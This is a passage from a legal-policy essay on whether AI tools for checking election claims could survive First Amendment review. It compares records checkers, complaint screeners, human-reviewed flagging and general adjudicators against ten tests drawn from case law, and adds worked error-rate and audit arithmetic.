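The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. California defended AB 2839's required label on satire as a disclosure rule like those in campaign finance law, which courts review less strictly. Mendez disagreed, relying on a 1988 Supreme Court decision about facts that a state had required fundraisers to disclose. Under that decision, courts presume that speakers, not government, know best what to say and how to say it. Mendez held that even a rule requiring only transparency gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech.

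Requiring an accurate label can still be unlawful. Mendez cited a 2019 Ninth Circuit ruling against San Francisco, which had required a warning to fill 20 percent of certain advertisements. The court held that an undue burden is enough to invalidate a disclosure requirement, even a factual and uncontroversial one. California's lawyers asked Mendez to save the satire label by deleting only its font-size rule. He refused because the law would still require labels on satire but not on more harmful media made to deceive.

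A law requiring speakers to publish an AI's verdict on their own claims would be harder to defend than California's label. The maker of a parody knows that she altered the video, so California's label at least states a fact she accepts, but she may disagree with a model that rates her claim "false." Singapore's correction orders work in much the same way as a required verdict. An American version would face the objections that defeated California's disclaimers, as well as the objection to government judgments about political truth.

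A state could instead order the platform to attach the verdict. The speaker would not have to repeat it, but the platform would have to carry a message it had not chosen. The Supreme Court's 1974 ruling against Florida's right-of-reply law would probably bar such an order. X's users add notes under rules that X adopted, so those notes involve no state compulsion.

Government can also correct falsehoods through its own speech. Mendez suggested that California could fund educational campaigns about AI or set up committees to combat deceptive election content. A state agency could publish a model's findings on its own website, under its own name, without requiring anyone else to display them. The risk is that advertisers and platforms would turn speakers away because of those findings. The billboard company in Ohio turned a speaker away even before there was a finding.

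## Which forms of AI enforcement could survive?

An AI system would be most likely to survive in an American court if it compared posts about voting dates and polling places with official records, only informed voters, and left any punishment to a judge. A state law requiring a system to rule on political claims in general and remove the false ones would almost certainly fail, though a company could lawfully run such a system. No court has ruled on either design, so these are inferences from cases about human officials, in which the courts did not fully agree.

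### Ten tests

The courts' reasons for striking down or upholding laws against election lies suggest ten tests for a new one.

| Test | What would meet it | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | A short list of claims, covering errors in both directions | Courts favor it, but it did not save Minnesota's voting law |
| Checkable fact | A record answers the question without interpretation | Helpful, but not enough alone |
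| Knowledge | The speaker knew that the statement was false | Needed, but not enough alone |
| Materiality | Trivial errors do not count | Ohio's law failed partly for lack of it |
| Tangible harm | Someone relied on the lie and lost something | Courts disagree about whether an attempt is enough |
| Limits on who complains | Rivals cannot start a case | Probably helps |
| Early screening | Weak complaints end before the speaker has to answer | Ohio's law failed partly for lack of it |
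| Speaker, not carrier | Billboard companies and platforms face no penalty | Ohio's law failed partly for lack of it |
| Decision in time | A final ruling before the vote, with no damaging early finding | No law has managed it reliably |
| Independent final judge | A court decides, and the state has to prove its case | Needed if the state wants to stop speech in advance |

A law that met all ten could still fail, and a court might excuse one that missed a few. The harm test is the least certain. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit allowed a state to punish people who lied to get into farm buildings, because the lie led to trespass, which the law has long treated as a wrong. Minnesota defended its voting law by arguing that keeping people from voting was a comparable harm. Stras disagreed, because American law has no similarly old tradition of punishing false statements about voting. The Michigan Supreme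 Court, by contrast, accepted an attempt to deter or influence a voter as enough.

Even a rule limited to checkable facts can reach protected speech. In the 1964 libel case that created the actual malice rule, one disputed claim was that police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times. Eugene Volokh, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that anyone could have verified that number, yet the Supreme Court treated the claim as criticism of government that a state could not punish. A post saying that a county closed a polling place to keep students from voting likewise contains a checkable fact and an accusation against officials. A cautious system would check whether the polling place had closed but would not judge the accusation.

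Volokh also doubts that letting only prosecutors bring cases would save a broad law. That limit would stop rival candidates from filing bogus complaints, but prosecutors have political loyalties of their own and could choose their targets accordingly.

### Comparing posts with official records

Suppose a state election office ran software that found public posts giving a voting date, polling place or deadline, checked them against the official answer, and replied in the office's name when the two differed. If someone appeared to be spreading a wrong date on purpose, the office could send the evidence to a prosecutor, and a court would decide the case.

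This design does well on most of the tests. Its subject is narrow, a wrong election date is plainly material, and it requires nothing of rivals or platforms. In his ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez was troubled by vagueness and cited a rule that people must be able to use facts they know to avoid breaking the law. This design avoids that problem because a speaker can look up an election date as easily as the state can.

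AI enforcement would have to cover a narrower subject than many people have assumed. In 2022 Volokh listed lies about "the when, where, how, and who of elections" as the easiest to regulate, because most are easy to verify. An essay in Tablet on a federal prosecution over voting memes expected that courts would "likely uphold a narrow ban" on lies about the same four things. But the Eighth Circuit's 2026 ruling showed that who may vote can be a matter of real legal dispute. A records checker should leave out eligibility, or at least the questions about it that courts have not settled. It should correct errors that encourage people to vote when they aren't allowed to as well as errors that keep people home, since Stras faulted Minnesota for punishing only the second kind.

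Comparing a post with an official record can show that the post is wrong, but not that its author knew it was. If the election office replies with the correct election date and the author posts the wrong one again, the author will find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

Public replies could also make prosecution harder to justify under strict scrutiny. If the office can find wrong dates within minutes and answer them publicly, a defendant will argue that the state never needed the criminal law. The state's best response would be that its replies do not reach the recipients of private messages, such as the Detroit robocall.

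If the office instead ordered platforms to delete what its software flagged, the design would lose most of its advantages. Such an order would burden the platforms, conflict with Section 230 and stop speech before a court had ruled. Stras wrote that a trial judge who blocks speech in advance can be a censor, just as an agency can.

A company faces none of these limits and can remove a wrong date under its own rules, as Meta, X and YouTube already say they do. It would still be wise to consider whether a user knew the date was wrong before suspending the account. A volunteer who mistypes a date needs a correction, and suspending her in the last week of a campaign would also keep her from posting anything else.

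### Three posts about election day

The 2026 midterm elections were on Tuesday, November 3. Suppose a post in October said, "Polls are open Wednesday, November 4. Don't miss it!" A records checker would first have to identify which election the post was about, since local elections can fall on other days. It would then find the mismatch and reply with the correct date. A state could not punish the author on this evidence, because the post looks like a mistake. If the author had texted the same message to thousands of voters in one party's strongest precincts, and emails showed that she wanted them to miss the election, the case would come close to meeting Michigan's test.

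Now suppose the post said, "Reminder: Republicans vote Tuesday, Democrats vote Wednesday." It would conflict with the records in the same way, but most readers would recognize it as an old joke. A model usually can too, though not always, and some people will miss even a familiar joke. The federal prosecution Volokh mentions was of Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, and two years later a federal appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the images.

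A platform can avoid judging whether a post is false or a joke by showing the official voting date under every post that mentions when to vote. The platform would not be accusing anyone of lying. A state that required the notice would face the objections to compelled labels, including Mendez's point that a disclaimer can ruin a joke.

The hardest post to judge is one that is true because the rules have just changed. On April 30, 2026, two days before early voting was due to start, Louisiana's governor suspended the state's U.S. House primaries because the Supreme Court had struck down the state's congressional map. He said the other races would go ahead as planned, according to Axios' *Louisiana halts House elections after Supreme Court map ruling* (2026). The House races stayed on the ballot, but the secretary of state said officials would not count votes in them, New Hampshire Public Radio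 (2026) reported.

That afternoon a Louisianan could have truthfully posted, "Don't bother voting for Congress on May 16. It won't count." Software would likely have flagged this as a typical attempt at voter suppression. The printed ballot and any copy of the state's election calendar made that morning would have contradicted it. The simpler statement "The primary is May 16" was now true for the Senate race and false for the House races, so no single verdict could be right for both.

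Louisiana legislators had moved the primary from April 18 to May in a special session in late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Louisiana suspends primary elections after Supreme Court strikes down congressional map*. A checker that relied on the old calendar would have flagged people for giving the correct date.

A records checker therefore needs data on when each record last changed and which races that record covers. When two official sources conflict, or an official has announced a change in the past few days, the checker should hold its reply and ask the election office. This takes time, but a false correction from the state just before early voting would mislead voters with more authority than a stranger's post.

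### Screening complaints

Complaint-screening software would drop complaints that were plainly frivolous or that objected to an opinion, before the accused speaker had to respond. A court would hear the rest, and the software would never rule on whether a statement was true.

Ohio's figures give a rough idea of how many speakers an AI that screens out weak complaints might spare. Panels there dismissed 260 complaints over ten years for lack of probable cause, and the Commission found 90 violations. As an illustration with invented rates, assume a screener would have caught 80 percent of the 260 and wrongly dropped 5 percent of the 90. Then 208 speakers would never have had to answer a complaint, and four or five complainants with good cases would have had to ask a judge to reinstate their complaints. Wrongly dropping a complaint does not restrict speech, so this design is less dangerous than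 one that looks for falsehoods.

The screener should drop only complaints that are clearly about opinion, since courts have disagreed about where opinion ends. The state should also say nothing publicly about the complaints that pass. If a campaign could announce that the state's AI had cleared its complaint, voters might think the state had found the challenged statement false, as they could when Ohio found probable cause.

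However, adding an AI screener would not make an unconstitutional law valid. In Ohio, it would fix the lack of screening that Cole objected to but leave the law's other defects in place. Minnesota already had judges screen complaints, and a court still struck down its law on ballot questions. Screening fits defamation suits better, because courts have already accepted defamation law. Many states let a speaker ask a judge to dismiss a weak suit over public speech early, and software could help the judge find such suits sooner. Whether a state could let software dismiss a lawsuit without a judge's approval is untested.

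At a company, a screener would filter user reports. This would be useful in the last days of a campaign, when one side's supporters may report the same true post thousands of times. The company would have to make sure the software judged the reports by their content, not their number.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

In the third design, a model flags posts and a person decides what to do with them. The speaker gets notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal. As company policy, this is the best of the designs that cover political claims in general, and European law already requires much of it.

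A state law that used AI to flag campaign claims and let an official decide whether they were false would fare badly in court. The official would be doing the same job as a member of the Ohio Elections Commission. Notice and an appeal would help, but courts have objected to the state making such judgments at all. The procedure would be stronger if the official could only ask a judge to act and the post stayed up until the judge ruled. The law would still need to cover a narrow subject and require proof that the speaker knowingly lied.

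The value of this design depends on whether the reviewer makes the decision or defers to the computer, as Citron found officials tend to do. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task, so they are only a rough guide to political speech, but they suggest that a human reviewer helps most with jokes, local context and slogans with two meanings, and least with confirming a polling date.

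The reviewers' workload also matters. The hypothetical system that was right 95 percent of the time flagged 68,000 posts out of a million, of which 49,000 were true. One person spending two minutes on each flagged post would need about 57 forty-hour weeks to review them all. If reviewers upheld every correct flag and caught half of the wrong ones, 24,500 true posts would stay flagged, and only 44 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. That is better than the original 28 percent, but few people would accept that level of accuracy from a court.

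How often reviewers agree with a model doesn't show whether they are catching its errors or deferring to it. The senior fact-checkers who often sided with the NewsBench judge against the experts may have been persuaded by good reasons or just by fluent writing. A platform could test whether its reviewers defer to the model by having them judge some posts before seeing its verdict, and by including some posts with deliberately wrong verdicts.

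People with plenty of time and a full record also disagree. When Michigan's appeals court reconsidered the charges over the Detroit robocall, two judges upheld them. Redford (2024), in *People of the State of Michigan v John Macauley Burkman*, would have dismissed them because he thought the call concerned the consequences of voting, not its procedures.

Appeals correct some mistakes. The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed roughly a third of the decisions that European users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. This does not show that a third of all decisions were wrong, because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figure also covers decisions about many kinds of content, including spam and nudity.

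A high success rate on appeal does not show that appeals fix most errors either. Suppose 5 percent of the people behind the 49,000 wrongly flagged posts appealed and won, and 1 percent of the people behind the 19,000 false posts appealed and lost. Appeals would succeed 93 percent of the time (2,450 of 2,640), but 46,550 wrong flags would remain. To estimate its error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample of all flags, including those nobody appealed.

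### A general adjudicator

The fourth design is an AI system that judges any political claim and removes the ones it rates false. It would rule in time and would not need rivals to file complaints, but as state law it would fail nearly every other test. The table applies if the state uses each system as described above and the third and fourth cover all kinds of campaign claims.

| Test | Records checker | Complaint screener | Flags for officials to decide | General adjudicator |
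|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | Passes without eligibility | Depends on the law behind it | Fails | Fails |
| Checkable fact | Passes, except when records conflict | Untested on the line between fact and opinion | Fails for many claims | Fails for many claims |
| Knowledge | Court must find it | Court must find it | Official must find it | Fails |
| Materiality | Passes | Depends on the law behind it | Possible if the rule requires it | Possible if the rule requires it |
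| Tangible harm | Untested | Depends on the law behind it | Fails | Fails |
| Limits on who complains | Passes | Fails if anyone can still file | Passes if only the model flags | Passes, but the state picks what to scan |
| Early screening | Passes | Passes | Passes if the official acts before notifying anyone | Fails |
| Speaker, not carrier | Passes if the state only replies | Depends on the law behind it | Fails if platforms must remove posts | Fails |
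| Decision in time | Passes for replies, not for prosecutions | Faster, but the court may still be late | Depends on the workload | Passes |
| Independent final judge | Passes | Passes | Fails unless a court decides | Fails |

A company could run the general adjudicator without violating the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court's reasoning about platforms as editors might even protect it. For a company, the tests are only a guide to good practice, but by that guide running the adjudicator is a bad idea. At the accuracy and base rate assumed earlier, most of its removals would be mistakes, and speakers could not ask a judge for relief. A company that wanted to cover political claims in general would do better to add context and leave posts up.

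### Safeguards for the model itself

The model behind an AI system can change overnight, a problem courts never had to consider with Ohio's commissioners. Such a system therefore needs some protections that the ten tests leave out.

The operator should publish the system's instructions, the list of subjects it covers and the version in use, and keep each version so that a speaker can rerun a disputed verdict. A records checker's published rule would be nearly complete, because it requires only that a date match the official one. Much of a general adjudicator's rule would remain hidden in the model's weights.

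Freezing the model before an election gives speakers a stable rule. A 60-day freeze would match the period that Minnesota's voting law covers. The operator must still update the official records during the freeze, as Louisiana shows. A freeze also leaves in place any fault that appears during the campaign, so a sensible exception would allow fixes that remove flags but not fixes that add them, with a public log of each fix.

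Requiring two models to agree would reduce wrong flags, but by less than it seems. If each wrongly flags 5 percent of true posts and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.25 percent of true posts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 2.6 percent, about ten times as much. In general, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A records checker would gain more from a second source than from a second model, for example by comparing the state's calendar with the county's.

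Outside auditors need to test enough posts to support what they report. Suppose an operator says its system wrongly flags no more than one true post in a thousand. An auditor who tested 100 true posts and found no errors would learn little, because a system ten times worse would pass that test more than a third of the time. To be 95 percent confident in the operator's claim, she would need about 3,000 true posts without a single wrong flag, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. To check that the system treats two parties equally well, she would need about 3,000 true posts from each.

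Those posts should be the kind of political speech that the system will judge, including satire and attacks on candidates. A system that handles spam and celebrity rumors well can have a low overall error rate and still do badly on campaign slogans. The operator should report both how many true posts the system flags and how many lies it catches, because a single accuracy figure can hide that it does well on one measure by doing badly on the other.

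### Too much or too little

Civil libertarians have good reason to fear that a narrow enforcement tool will be expanded. Minnesota first restricted defamatory speech about candidates, then added speech about ballot questions, and in 2023 passed a voting law that covered statements about eligibility as well as dates and polling places. When the Minnesota Voters Alliance sued over that law, Anoka County countersued for damages and an order restraining the group. Judge Stras counted the time and money the group spent fighting the county's claim as an injury in itself.

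Software makes this kind of growth easier. Ohio would have needed more commissioners and hearing rooms to take on a new subject. An agency using a language model could add one by typing a sentence into its instructions. A legislature can slow this down by listing the permitted subjects in the statute and setting an expiry date. It can also require a system that only matches dates, places and deadlines against a fixed set of records. Officials could not use such a system to rate the Driehaus billboard, and anyone who wanted a broader one would have to build it in public view.

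Enforcement by companies will not necessarily grow. Meta, X and YouTube have all narrowed their rules on election falsehoods in recent years, but each chose to do so and can reverse the change without approval from a court or legislature.

The designs most likely to survive in court would miss most of the lies that matter, as people who worry more about lies than about censorship point out. A records checker would not flag a fabricated recording of a candidate, an invented criminal conviction, or a claim that voting machines had switched millions of votes. It would have been little help against most of the Detroit robocall, because no official calendar records what police or debt collectors will do with voters' information.

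Volokh considered a law limited to the last three days of a campaign, when opponents have the least time to reply. He thought the threat of punishment after the election might deter some liars, even though no court could rule before the vote. He still preferred to rely on rival candidates and the press, which he called "the least bad of a bad set of options." An AI system could judge a statement within those three days, but a state that removed the statement on that basis would be stopping speech before a judge had heard the speaker. A candidate falsely said to have a criminal conviction could still sue for defamation, though the court probably wouldn't rule until after the winner had taken office.
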